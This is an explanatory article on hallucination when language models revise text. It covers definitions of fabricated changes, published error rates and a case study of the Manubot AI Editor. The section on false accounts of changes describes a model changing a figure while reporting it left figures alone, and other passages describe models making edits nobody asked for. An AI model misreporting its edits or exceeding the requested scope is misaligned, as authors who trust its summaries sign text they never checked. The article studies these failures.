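# Hallucination when language models revise text: what counts as a fabricated change, and what case studies and error rates can show

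## How language models revise a text, and what hallucination has meant

A language model asked to correct, shorten or polish a document sometimes introduces statements that the author never made, such as a changed figure or a cause nobody proposed. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, a loose term for fluent model output that lacks support. The term comes from work on other tasks, mainly translation, summarizing and question answering, and needs some adjustment to fit revision.

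Revision is a common use of these systems. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a representative sample of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot and found that writing was its main use at work. According to a Harvard summary of the study, writing made up 40% of work-related messages, and about two-thirds of those dealt with text that already existed. (That share includes requests to critique or summarize, so it overstates revision proper.)

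### Two ways to deliver a revision

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Developers first train the model to do this on large amounts of text. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains that this stage alone produces a model that completes text, and that two further stages make it useful: training on pairs of instructions and responses, then training toward the responses people prefer. In a revision task, the model is asked to change an existing text and return the changed version. It receives the instruction and the original text as one long sequence and generates the revision by continuing that sequence.

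The simplest way for a model to deliver a revision is to write the whole document out again. It generates a new text from the first token to the last, so it has to predict even the sentences that should stay the same. *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) examined three collections of edits, one of short documents and two of bug fixes in code, and found that between 74% and 98% of the tokens in the correct result were in lines that a program could have copied straight from the input. When a model regenerates the text, nothing in the procedure forces its predictions for those tokens to match the original.

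This is why regenerating a whole text puts every sentence at risk, including those the user didn't ask to change and may not reread. Suppose a model wrongly alters one sentence in a thousand when it should be copying, and suppose these errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in a document of $n$ sentences is then $1-(1-0.001)^n$, or about 33% for 400 sentences. The rate is invented and real errors probably cluster, so the 33% is only illustrative, but the risk does grow with the length of the document.

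The slips also tend to make the text more fluent. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), a study of how to make models correct errors and change nothing else, attributes this tendency to the way developers train the models. A model is presumably more likely to alter an awkward but exact sentence than a smooth one.

The other way is to issue targeted replacements. Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, which the AI company documents for its Claude models, has a command with two main parts, the old text and the new text. The software looks for the old text in the file, where it must match exactly, down to the spaces, and must occur only once. If the software finds no match, or several, it should return an error and leave the file alone. Otherwise it puts the new text in place of the old and touches nothing else. So a model that misquotes the passage it wants to change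 gets an error message, whereas the same slip during regeneration would go straight into the document. (The tool also has a command that creates a file from text the model supplies in full, which is the first method again.)

Replacement can fail because short passages often occur more than once, and the software then can't tell which one the model meant. In a round-trip test by Liu, this ambiguity reduced exact recovery of the correct result to between 81% and 94%. Liu's alternative is to have the model name a range of lines, which a program then copies exactly. The model can still choose the wrong range, and a range that is off by one drops or repeats a line.

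A larger limitation is that the model can write anything in the replacement text, which can be as short as a comma or as long as a whole section. *Text Generation with Text-Editing Models* (Malmi, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes older models that predicted edit operations on the source. Some could insert only phrases from a restricted list, which left them little room to invent a sentence. Anthropic's replacement command has no such list.

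Commercial products use both targeted edits and full regeneration, and users may determine which one applies without knowing it. OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024) describes how the company trained GPT-4o, a model it has since superseded, to make targeted edits when the user highlighted a passage and otherwise to favor rewriting. Anthropic's current add-in for Microsoft Word edits only the passage the user selects. Targeted edits can be less expensive. *LEDGER* (2026), which presents a system for editing long documents, notes that the output of full regeneration grows in proportion to the document. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) reason that targeted changes should also reduce accidental corruption, although the four models they tested with a basic set of tools did somewhat worse with the tools than without them.

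### The range of revision tasks

Users ask language models for revisions that range from correcting a comma to adding a page. These tasks differ in how much of the original the model may change and whether it may add anything new.

| Task | A typical request | What the model may change |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal correction | Fix the spelling and grammar | Clear errors only |
| Copyediting | Polish this and make it consistent | Clumsy wording as well |
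| Rewriting | Put this in a warmer tone | Nearly all the wording, none of the claims |
| Shortening | Cut this by half | The wording, and which claims stay |
| Simplification | Make this readable for a general audience | Wording and level of detail, perhaps with a few explanations |
| Updating | Put in this year's figures | Claims that have gone out of date |
| Expansion | Add a paragraph on the risks | New claims are the point |

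For minimal correction, the narrowest kind of revision, standard tests penalize a wrong change more heavily than a missed error. But a user who types "correct the grammar" into a chatbot rarely gets minimal correction. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) compares levels of editing on texts by language learners, from an expert's minimal corrections up to paraphrase. At one level in between, a model has instructions to correct grammatical errors but no limit on its edits. Models with such instructions routinely mix necessary fixes with optional changes of style.

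Most of the tasks in EditEval, a collection of editing tests that *G-SPEED* (2023) used to compare models, fall in the middle of the range. The tasks include fluency, coherence, paraphrasing, simplification and neutralization, which means removing biased wording from a sentence. Neutralization often requires changing only a word or two, so a model that rewrites freely can harm the text more than it can improve it. In *Reviser* (2026), small models trained to rewrite scored worse on such items than a program that returned the input unchanged.

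Expansion differs from other requests because the user wants claims that the original lacks, so the model has to get them from elsewhere. To avoid hallucination, *Text Editing by Command* (2020) paired each editing command with source material for the model to draw on. One sample prompt for Anthropic's Word add-in is a request to add a fourth risk about customer concentration. If neither the document nor an attached file has information about the company's customers, the model can only write something generic or make something up. Updating a text raises the same problem, as does simplification, to a lesser extent, when the model explains a technical term.

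### What a diff shows

A diff is a marked-up comparison of two versions of a text, and it looks much like tracked changes in a word processor. A program finds the stretches that the versions share and marks everything else as deleted or inserted. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows an easy case, in which a person has corrected a chatbot's answer about a director's first film. Only the year, the title and a sentence about a prize are marked, so the reader can see the whole correction at a glance.

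Now take a paragraph that a model has rewritten from end to end. (The example is made up.)

> Original: The survey reached 412 households in two districts. Response was lower in the north.
>
> Revision: Across two districts, 412 households took part in the survey, with fewer replies from the north because of flooding.

The diff will keep "412 households" and a few small words, strike out most of the first version and insert most of the second. Nothing in the original supports the added flooding. "Took part" and "reached" are also different claims, since an interviewer can reach a household that then declines to answer. A strict reader might add that "lower response" refers to a rate, while "fewer replies" refers to a count. The diff is accurate but nearly useless here, because it shows the flooding and the change of verb in the same colored block as the harmless rewording, and the reader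 still has to compare the sentences claim by claim to find them.

Malmi and colleagues note that there is often more than one way to turn a pair of texts into a list of edits, so two programs can disagree about which words were kept. The size of a marked edit is also a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Laban and colleagues give the example of a recipe in which changing 200 grams of butter to 800 alters one character but ruins the dish, while rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg alters more characters but leaves the recipe the same.

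Researchers therefore also use tools that compare meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A model judge is a language model that grades or compares texts in place of a human reader. In *LEDGER*, for instance, a model judge compared machine edits with human edits of the same documents. Both tools are practical to run on thousands of texts, but Laban and colleagues found such generic measures too coarse to reliably catch subtle changes in meaning.

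### From detached translations to false answers

The word "hallucination" first had a positive meaning in computer vision, where it referred to filling in plausible detail, for example to sharpen a coarse image (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*). Researchers working on text then used it for a fault, usually one defined relative to a source. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collects definitions from 2017 to 2020, most of which describe text that reads well but is unfaithful to the input. In machine translation, the early cases were outputs unrelated to the sentence the system was supposed to translate.

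Research on summarization introduced more precise terms. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a summary hallucinated if any part of it was unsupported by the input document. One of their examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary mentioned "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", who appears in the article only as Goldsmith's likely rival. Maynez and colleagues labeled this hallucination intrinsic because the system had garbled material from the article. Another system dated the election to 2016, as did the human-written summary. They labeled this hallucination extrinsic because the date, though correct, was not in the article.

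Ji and colleagues define the two types a little differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it. If an article dates the approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of another vaccine, which the article never mentions, the error is extrinsic. The two versions mostly agree, but they can differ on a case like the "former mayor", which Maynez and colleagues fault because the article does not confirm it. Later surveys, including that of Huang and colleagues, use the contradiction test.

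The 2016 date also shows the need for two more terms. Faithfulness is the output's agreement with the text it was made from, and factuality is its agreement with the world. The date is factual but unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions if they were true and improved the summary, but conceded that the field had no consensus. The case for accepting them is weaker in revision, because the text usually goes out under the author's name and the author may not know about the addition.

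*Zero-Shot Multi-task Hallucination Detection* (2024) applies a stricter standard to paraphrase. It counts a paraphrase as a hallucination if it is not equivalent in meaning to the source, so each text must follow from the other. A paraphrase that only drops a sentence fails this test. The standard suits tasks in which the meaning must not change, but it counts omissions and inventions alike, so anyone measuring how often models make things up has to separate the two.

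The meaning of "hallucination" then widened as people asked chatbots questions without attaching a document, and the errors they noticed were false statements about the world. Huang and colleagues therefore divided hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness, and included departures from the user's instruction in the second group. By that standard, an unrequested change can count as a hallucination even if it is true and harmless. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, apply the older pair of terms to question answering by replacing the source with a "ground truth". A model that names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* then commits an intrinsic hallucination, a term that in this usage means little more than a wrong answer.

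Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to unify these usages. They argue that every definition assumes a reference for what is true, a view of how much of that reference the model can see, and a rule for settling conflicts. Suppose a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The model has hallucinated if the reference is the passage, but not if it is the real world.

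In free question answering, the user supplies no source text for the model to be faithful to. If a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and attaches nothing, whoever checks the answer has to look up the prize records. When a model revises a text, a checker can look for the basis of each claim in the original and anything else the user supplied, often without knowing much about the subject.

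The unified definition, however, counts only false claims as hallucinations, not claims whose truth is unknown. An added claim that the original neither supports nor contradicts, like the flooding in the survey example, would not count unless the checker also treats the original as a complete account. Liu, Gangal and colleagues stipulate this for the article in their own summarization example.

Comparing a revision with the original shows whether it is faithful, but not whether it is factually correct. Suppose a draft says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. If the model keeps the name, the revision is faithful but still wrong. Correcting the name makes the text more accurate but less faithful, and whether the author would want that depends on what they asked for.

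## What counts as a fabricated change

Whether the switch from Murakami to Fosse was an error depends on which of three questions a checker asks. Does the original, or anything else the user supplied, support the new content? Did the user ask for or allow the change? Is the new content true?

A change is fabricated if it makes the revised text assert something that neither the original nor any other supplied material supports, whether the model added a claim or altered one. The user's permission and the truth of the claim do not affect whether the change counts as fabricated, though truth does affect how much harm it can do.

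The answers often differ, as they do in each of these invented cases.

| The user's request | What the model does | Support | Permission | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish the wording | Rewords the author's false claim that Murakami won | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correct the spelling only | Rewrites an accurate paragraph but keeps its meaning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correct the spelling only | Copies a wrong date from the introduction into the conclusion | Yes | No | No |
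| Add some background on the city | Adds the correct population from memory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Add some background on the city | Adds a wrong population from memory | No | Yes | No |
| Polish the wording | Replaces Murakami with Fosse | No | No | Yes |

The last three changes are fabricated, although two of them are true and two had the user's permission.

Published definitions disagree about what makes text a hallucination. Alansari and Luqman use truth as the test, describing hallucination as fluent text without a basis in accurate information. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, likewise uses the phrase "plausible yet nonfactual content". A truth test would count the reworded Murakami claim as a hallucination, even though the author made that claim, but would not count the switch to Fosse. Cossio also describes a formal definition,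 in which each input has a single correct output and any mismatch is a hallucination. That definition doesn't work for revision, because a paragraph has many acceptable revisions.

Other definitions depend on whether the user's instruction allowed the change. *HyperEdit* (2025), which presents a method for training models to edit text, requires an edit to follow the user's intent and leave everything else unchanged. Huang and colleagues count departures from the instruction as hallucinations. In their example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and the model correctly answers "Paris" instead of translating it.

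Research on code shows that a model can make correct edits that nobody asked for. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) gave models broken programs and compared each repair with the smallest one known to work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at a high setting, fixed about 82% of the programs but did more than four times as much unnecessary editing as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The study predates both companies' current models. Even when extra edits don't harm the program, they can give the programmer more to review.

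### One paragraph, eight revisions

The following invented paragraph comes from a study of nurses. The user asks a model to correct the grammar and polish the wording.

> We asked 84 nurses at two hospitals to keep a sleep diary for a month. Among those who finished it, the nurses on night shifts sleeps about five hours a day. Short sleep may raise the risk of medication errors (Okafor, 2018). We collected the diaries in March.

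Assume for now that everything in it is accurate. Here are eight changes the model might make.

| Change | Support | Permission | Truth | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sleeps" becomes "slept" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Requested correction |
| "about five hours" becomes "roughly five hours" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Harmless rewording |
| "Among those who finished it" disappears | No | No | Unknown | Fabricated (altered claim) |
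| "may raise" becomes "raises" | No | No | Unknown | Fabricated (altered claim) |
| "84" becomes "48" | No | No | No | Fabricated (altered claim) |
| The model adds that five hours is less than the seven or more that sleep specialists recommend for adults | No | No | Yes | Fabricated (added claim) |
| The model adds that five hours is less than the ten that sleep specialists recommend for adults | No | No | No | Fabricated (added claim) |
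| The last sentence disappears | No new claim | No | No new claim | Omission |

Even the grammar fix involves a choice between "sleep" and "slept". Both agree with "nurses", but "sleep" would describe a habit, while "slept" describes what happened during the month. The original supports "slept" because its other verbs about the study are in the past tense.

Replacing "about" with "roughly" is safe, but some apparent synonyms change the meaning. If the model wrote "medical errors" for "medication errors", a reader would think the sentence also covered misdiagnosis and surgical mistakes. Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, call this overgeneralization, where the model replaces a narrower concept with a broader one and the claim no longer matches the source.

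The dropped caveat is harder to classify, because the model only deleted words. But the remaining sentence now covers every night-shift nurse in the study, including those who gave up on the diary, which the original never claimed. Deleting the last sentence doesn't broaden any claim, so it is only an omission.

Suppose, though, that the last sentence had been "The diaries did not record naps." Without it, a reader will probably take five hours as the nurses' total sleep. Every remaining sentence still matches the original word for word, so this is best classified as a serious omission. The distinction is somewhat arbitrary, but two checkers can apply it the same way. The model has altered a claim if the wording of a surviving sentence now amounts to a stronger claim than it did before.

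Changing "may raise" to "raises" turns a possibility into a finding. Liu, Gangal and colleagues warn against treating "X is true" and "X is likely true" as the same claim when a checker splits a text into claims to test. Their own definition counts only false claims, so it might miss this change, since the original leaves open whether short sleep raises the risk. Testing whether the original supports the revised claim catches it. The citation makes the error worse, because the revised sentence credits Okafor with a stronger result than the original did. Changing "raises" to "may raise" makes the author sound less sure than they were, but it invents nothing, because the weaker claim follows from the stronger one.

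The two added recommendations get the same classification although one is true and the other false. A checker who has only the original can't tell which is true, and the author may not be able to either, so finding out takes research. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) sorted unsupported names, dates and numbers into true and false in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. Their annotators often had to search the web, and they labeled an item non-factual if they found nothing either way.

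A checker also has to decide how much inference counts as support. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) addresses the same problem in machine-written descriptions of images. Under its guide, annotators mark "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach, but accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower stands in the background. In a similar text example from Huang and colleagues, a summary changes a news item's mention of a Dr. Kim to "Dr. Kim from South Korea". The guess is reasonable, but the name doesn't establish it. In the nurses paragraph, "hospital nurses" follows from the original, but "female nurses" doesn't, even if most of them were probably women.

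### When the model corrects the author

The paragraph might instead contain an error. In this case, Okafor's study came out in 2019, but the author typed 2018 by mistake. The model is asked only to polish the wording, but it changes the year from memory.

Calling this a fabricated change seems unreasonable, because the new date is right and the author would probably be grateful. An editor who noticed the mistake and left it alone would be doing a poor job.

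In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify even true corrections as hallucinations when they contradict the source. They planted errors in texts to measure how often models make such corrections. In their example, a student has written that Confucius was an American philosopher of the Civil War period. When a user asks for a summary, the model describes him as a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. If the user is a teacher, the summary hides the errors the teacher needed to see. Li and colleagues add that people who analyze documents in law, medicine and science may also need errors in the originals preserved.

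Their argument is most convincing when the text is evidence of what somebody wrote, such as a witness statement, a quotation or an exam answer. It is weaker when writers are revising their own drafts and want them to be accurate, as most presumably do.

There is still good reason to count the new date as fabricated, because the author can't tell whether a silent edit from memory is a correction or a mistake. If the model had changed a correct 2019 to 2018, the edit would look the same and have just as little evidence behind it. The model may also lack information the author has, for instance that the 2018 version was a preprint with different results. A careful count should therefore record the change as both fabricated and true. A model could give the author the same help without the risk by leaving the date alone and adding a note asking the author to check it.

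Whether a change is fabricated depends on the material the user supplied. If the user included a reference list that dates Okafor's study to 2019, the correction isn't fabricated, even if the user didn't want it. If the draft had instead described 84 nurses, 40 at one hospital and 45 at the other, the figures wouldn't add up, but the model would have no basis for choosing which one to change. Changing 84 to 85 would be a guess, and so would changing 45 to 44.

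Vendeville and colleagues assume that the source document is entirely truthful, so their scheme has no category for a true correction. Under their definitions, the new year would count as a contradiction of the source. That assumption is convenient for simplifying published abstracts, which they studied, but it is a poor fit for a draft.

### Other hard cases

A change is fabricated if nothing the model received supports it, even if another part of the document does. Suppose the user pastes in only the nurses paragraph and the model writes "two public hospitals". The hospitals are public, and the author says so ten pages earlier, so the author will see nothing wrong with the revision. But the model never received that page, so it guessed. If the user had supplied the whole document and asked for a revision of one paragraph, the same words would have support.

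To count fabrications, a checker needs to know what text the model received. An editing tool may send more of the document than the user highlighted, and a checker who reads only the highlighted passage will then count too many fabrications. If the model received only one paragraph, a checker who reads the whole document will count too few. A claim in the revision also has to be about the same thing as the matching claim in the text the model received. Cao and colleagues describe summaries that took a number from the article but attached it to a different event, so the number's presence in the article doesn't support the summary's claim.

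A request to expand a text gives the model permission to add claims. Suppose a user asks for two more sentences on sleep diaries, and the model explains that a sleep diary is a daily record of when a person sleeps, then adds that the nurses received a small payment for keeping one. Anyone can check the explanation against a reference work, but only the author knows whether the nurses were paid.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) take a strict view of such additions in *DocMEdit*. They ask models to update Wikipedia documents with a supplied set of facts, and they require those facts to support every new sentence. Vendeville and colleagues are more lenient because simplifying a text often calls for explanation. They count a new fact as a "clarification", not an error, if the intended reader needs it, and as "out-of-scope generation" if the reader doesn't. They stipulate that important facts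 are true, so a false explanation can't be a clarification.

The definition by support works worst for expansion. Taken literally, it counts the explanation of a sleep diary as fabricated, although the user asked for it and it is correct. Making an exception for correct background would bring back the test of truth and the research it requires. It is better to report additions the user invited separately from those made in a copyedit, and to check the invited ones against the facts. The invented payment would still be an error, because the user's request for more content didn't cover made-up events.

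A **shift of emphasis** is not a fabricated change if it adds no new assertion. For example, the model might move the sentence about medication errors to the top of the paragraph. This shifts the focus from nurses' sleep to patient safety but keeps every claim, though the author may well object if they didn't request it. Small added words need more care because they can introduce new claims. "Nurses on night shifts slept only about five hours" adds a mild judgment that most readers would accept. "The nurses worked night shifts and therefore slept about five hours" adds a cause that the original doesn't support.

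It can be hard to tell whether a change affects only style. Zeng and colleagues define an "unexpected style change" as one that doesn't alter the facts. In their example, the original sentence says the middle class is "often defined by" occupation, income and similar measures, while the model's version says it "traditionally is defined by" them. A strict reader could call that an altered claim, since a definition can be traditional without being common today.

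### False accounts of the changes

Chatbots often return a revised text with a short description of what they did. Suppose a model changes 84 nurses to 48 and describes its edits as grammar corrections that left all the figures alone. The new figure is a fabricated change. The false description is a second error, and it needs a separate count because it isn't part of the revised text. A description can also be false when the revision is flawless, for example if it lists a correction to a spelling mistake that was never there.

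Liu, Gangal and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a model operating a web page claims to have clicked a button that doesn't exist. They call this a hallucination about the state of the page. In a revision, the state consists of the original and revised texts, so many false claims about what changed are easy to check. A diff can show whether a figure changed, but it can't settle a vaguer claim such as "I kept your meaning".

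False accounts of a model's edits matter because some users will read the account without comparing the two versions. In a survey of 64 professionals reported in *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023), 17% said they copied a model's new version of a document verbatim. The same researchers built InkSync, an editor that relies on the model's own account of its edits. For each proposed edit, the model supplies the old text, the new text and a marker for whether the edit introduces new information. The editor warns the user if the marker is 1. The default is 0, so if the model invents a claim and omits the marker, the user sees no warning.

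A fabricated change still counts as fabricated when the model's account of its changes is accurate. If that account lists an added recommendation about seven hours of sleep, the addition still lacks support, but the author is much more likely to catch it.

### Narrow and broad definitions

The definition by support is broader than one that counts only invented claims, meaning content with no counterpart in the original, and narrower than one that counts any unfaithful change, including omissions.

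The narrow definition is closest to the ordinary meaning of "fabricated". A made-up recommendation is plainly a fabrication, whereas a lost "may" could result from clumsy compression. Checkers may also agree more easily on clear cases. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how well annotators agreed about machine summaries, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.75 for telling faithful summaries from clearly bad ones. It fell to 0.58 once the annotators also had to pick out questionable cases and grouped acceptable additions with the faithful summaries.

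The broad definition better serves the author's interests. An author who signs the revised text is responsible for all of it, and a missing caveat can mislead readers more than an invented detail. The checker also doesn't have to decide whether a deletion altered a claim or only removed it, which was the most awkward decision in the nurses paragraph.

Both definitions have a serious defect. The narrow one misses the change from 84 nurses to 48, because the model altered a sample size that was already in the original. When a user asks the model to shorten a text, the broad one would count every successful revision as unfaithful because it leaves things out. Counting added and altered claims, and reporting omissions alongside that count, avoids both problems, but it requires someone to make the awkward decisions about deletions.

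The choice of definition greatly affects the error count. If one revision of the nurses paragraph contained all eight changes, it would have two errors under the narrow definition, or one if the true addition didn't count. It would have five under the definition by support and six under the broad definition. If the user had asked only for grammar corrections, a checker who counted every unrequested change would also include "roughly" and get seven.

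Published error rates also depend on what is counted. Cao and colleagues examined 2,838 names, dates and numbers in summaries by BART, a model long since replaced. About 32% were either unsupported by the article or taken from it and used incorrectly. Nearly half of those were true, such as the first name and title that one summary added for "Mr Juncker". Cao and colleagues call these "factual hallucinations" and argue that many help the reader. Excluding them lowers the rate to about 17%.

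Bao and colleagues also define hallucination by whether the source supports the content, so a summary can be "factual yet unfaithful". They then sort hallucinations by how readers would react. World knowledge, common sense or logic supports benign hallucinations, which a reader would accept or even welcome. Unwanted ones lack that support, and readers disagree about questionable ones. The choice of which types to count affected both the models' error rates and their ranking. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, 39% of summaries had an unwanted hallucination, 52% had an unwanted or questionable one, and 66% had one of any type. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 49% had an unwanted hallucination and 84% had one of any type. Counting all types moved it from fourth place among ten models to a tie for seventh. These are not typical rates, because the researchers chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed,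 and both models are now obsolete.

The gap is wider still in Vendeville and colleagues' study of sentence simplification, a revision task. Annotators labeled sentences that systems based on language models had simplified in 2024. In 0.9% of the annotations, the simplified sentence contradicted general knowledge. In 13.5% it contradicted the source, in 15.7% it added something out of scope, and in 19.6% it lost important content. These categories overlap because one sentence can have several errors. In about 69%, there was at least one error of any kind, including faults of grammar and format. Someone could quote either 0.9% or 69% as the systems' error rate without misreporting a number.

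Papers can use the same label but define it differently. Vendeville and colleagues reserve "faithfulness hallucination" for claims that contradict the source. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (2025), which describes an entry in a competition on simplified scientific text, asked a model to apply the label to any information that the source doesn't support. Only the second definition covers the recommendation of seven hours of sleep.

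In *DocMEdit*, Zeng and colleagues require sentences unrelated to the supplied facts to stay unchanged. Besides added claims, they therefore count harmless rewording as an error, though they keep it separate from hallucination. This rule suits an update with a fixed list of facts, but if the user requested a polish, it would penalize the model for doing what the user asked.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to generate or rewrite articles. Editors may still ask a model for "refinements to their own writing" and adopt some of them after human review, provided the model "doesn't introduce content of its own". Wikipedia adopted the guideline in March 2026 after a discussion among more than 40 editors, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). A few days after that report, Boing Boing's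 *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted a version that allowed "basic copyedits", which sounds narrower, with the same condition about new content.

The condition makes no exception for true content, so adding the recommendation of seven hours of sleep would break it. Wikipedia's guideline also warns that a model can change a text's meaning until the cited sources no longer support it. For the nurses paragraph, an editor would have to check whether Okafor's study supports "raises" or only "may raise".

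## Case studies: reading revised texts line by line

The most direct way to look for fabricated changes is to read a revised text alongside its original. A case study does this for one or a few texts and describes the findings with examples. In an early and unusually detailed case study, *A publishing infrastructure for AI-assisted academic authoring* (2023), Pividori and Greene had language models revise three of their own manuscripts. They published an expanded version in a medical informatics journal under nearly the same title (Pividori and Greene, 2024). The models are long obsolete, so the findings are of historical interest, but the study's strengths and faults recur in newer work.

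### Three manuscripts, one paragraph at a time

Manubot is software for writing scientific papers collaboratively on GitHub, a site that keeps every version of a file. Pividori and Greene added the Manubot AI Editor, which splits a manuscript into paragraphs and sends each one to a model with instructions for that section of the paper. The model also receives the manuscript's title and keywords, but none of the other paragraphs. The tool collects the revised paragraphs into a set of proposed changes, which the authors can inspect as a diff and accept or reject.

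Pividori and Greene tried three OpenAI models and reported in detail only on the best, text-davinci-003. Most of the cheapest model's suggestions did not fit the original text at all. Of their three manuscripts, one introduced a correlation coefficient called CCC, one presented PhenoPLIER, a set of genetics methods, and one described the tool itself.

In the 2024 version, Pividori and Greene list four criteria for reading the diffs: whether a revision kept the original meaning, kept important details, introduced new and incorrect information, and preserved the format of citations and equations. In the 2023 version, they report nearly the same findings without such a list and call the assessment "necessarily subjective", so they may have drawn up the criteria after reading the diffs.

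The worst failure was in the results section of PhenoPLIER. The original paragraph described a CRISPR screen, in which researchers edit genes to see what changes, and used it to assess whether certain genes would make good drug targets. The model left out the screen and the names of the genes involved in regulating lipids. Instead, it described a nonexistent experiment and referred the reader to a nonexistent section.

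The model also added fabricated material to the methods section of the paper about the tool, including a formula apparently for predicting the cost of a revision. In another paragraph, it added the false claims that the language model had been trained on papers from the manuscript's field and that its output was ready for submission.

Another addition is harder to classify. An early paragraph in PhenoPLIER's methods section mentions two existing statistical methods, whose equations appear a few paragraphs later. When the model revised the early paragraph, it added the equations there. Pividori and Greene present this as a problem of missing context, and their wording suggests that the equations were correct. The addition is still a fabricated change, because the model had not received the later paragraphs and must have produced the equations from what it learned in training. The study's third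 criterion covers only information that is "new and incorrect", so it excludes additions like this one and is narrower than the definition by support.

The model damaged abstracts mostly by leaving things out. It cut the PhenoPLIER abstract from ten sentences to three and lost central concepts, including CRISPR. It removed background and some details of the method from the CCC abstract but kept the main ideas. In some other CCC paragraphs, it dropped important details and occasionally changed a sentence's meaning. Pividori and Greene give no examples of those altered sentences, though small alterations are the hardest fabricated changes to notice.

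The model also corrected a mistake that the authors had overlooked. A PhenoPLIER paragraph referred to an estimated effect, $\hat{\gamma}_l$, although the equation it discussed contained the true effect, $\gamma_l$. The model changed the symbol in the text to match the equation. This was not a fabricated change, because the equation was in the same paragraph and supported the correction.

Pividori and Greene concluded that the tool improved most paragraphs. They do not say how many paragraphs they read or how many contained each kind of fault, so nobody can calculate an error rate from their own reading.

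### The authors as readers

Authors have an advantage in checking revisions of their own work. An outsider who compared the two versions would see that the sentence about training was new, but might well have found it plausible. Pividori and Greene knew at once that it was false. They also published the complete diffs, so others can check their judgments and look for errors they missed.

These authors probably missed some inventions, so the ones they report are best taken as a minimum. People tend to see what they meant to write instead of what is on the page, and these authors had already overlooked the wrong symbol in their own discussion of an equation. A missing "may" is much easier to overlook than an invented experiment.

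The choice of texts is a weakness. Pividori and Greene used three of their own manuscripts, and they say they also used these to test and improve their prompts. Prompts tuned on a text are likely to work better on that text than on other people's writing. They also had a stake in the outcome, since they had built the tool and were promoting it. In Wittel's *AI-Assisted Authoring Tool Offers Timesaving and Transparency* (2023), a university news story, Greene says of the tool, "I have not seen a more responsible implementation than this one." Pividori also says there that people need to review the suggested changes. In the paper, Pividori and Greene report the tool's failures candidly, so they probably didn't flatter it deliberately, but they still decided which changes counted as minor.

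They also kept only one revision of each paragraph, which is a problem because the model picks its words partly at random. A second run might have left the CRISPR paragraph intact and ruined a different one. Suppose, for illustration, that a model invents something in a given paragraph on one run in five. A single run will then miss the problem 80% of the time, whereas ten runs will miss it only about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$). With a single run, we can't tell a rare error from one the model makes nearly every time.

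The tool also checked some revisions automatically while the authors were developing the prompts. According to Pividori and Greene's supplementary material, these tests checked, for example, whether an abstract was a single paragraph ending with a period and whether an introduction kept enough citations. A revision that included an invented experiment would still pass if it met these requirements.

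### Did the keywords cause the invention?

Pividori and Greene suspect that the model relied too heavily on the title and keywords. PhenoPLIER's keywords included "gene co-expression", "therapeutic targets" and "clustering of complex traits". The invented paragraph described a co-expression analysis for finding therapeutic targets, and it used "clusters of genes" where the original used "sets of genes".

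This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Pividori and Greene describe the original paragraph as already being about therapeutic targets, so that match proves little. Keywords also describe a manuscript's subject, so a model that used only the paragraph might produce some of the same words. The authors also mention another possible cause, that the paragraph was too short or too disconnected from its neighbors.

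The wording of the instructions may have contributed too. Pividori and Greene print their prompts in the online version of the 2024 paper. For results sections, they ask for a revision in which "the details are enough to clearly explain the outcomes", but a single paragraph may not contain those details. For methods sections, they ask that all equation definitions "are included". They presumably wanted the model to keep the equations it was given, but the phrase could also be read as a request to add some. That reading would explain the equations that appeared too early and the cost formula, which the keywords don't explain well.

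Researchers could separate these causes by having a model revise the CRISPR paragraph many times under each of three conditions: with the real title and keywords, with neither, and with those of an unrelated manuscript, such as one on bird migration. If the keywords cause the fabrications, there should be fewer without them, and the mismatched keywords should introduce material about birds. Further runs could include the neighboring paragraphs or replace the request for details and equations with an instruction to add nothing. The people judging the revisions should not know which prompt produced each one.

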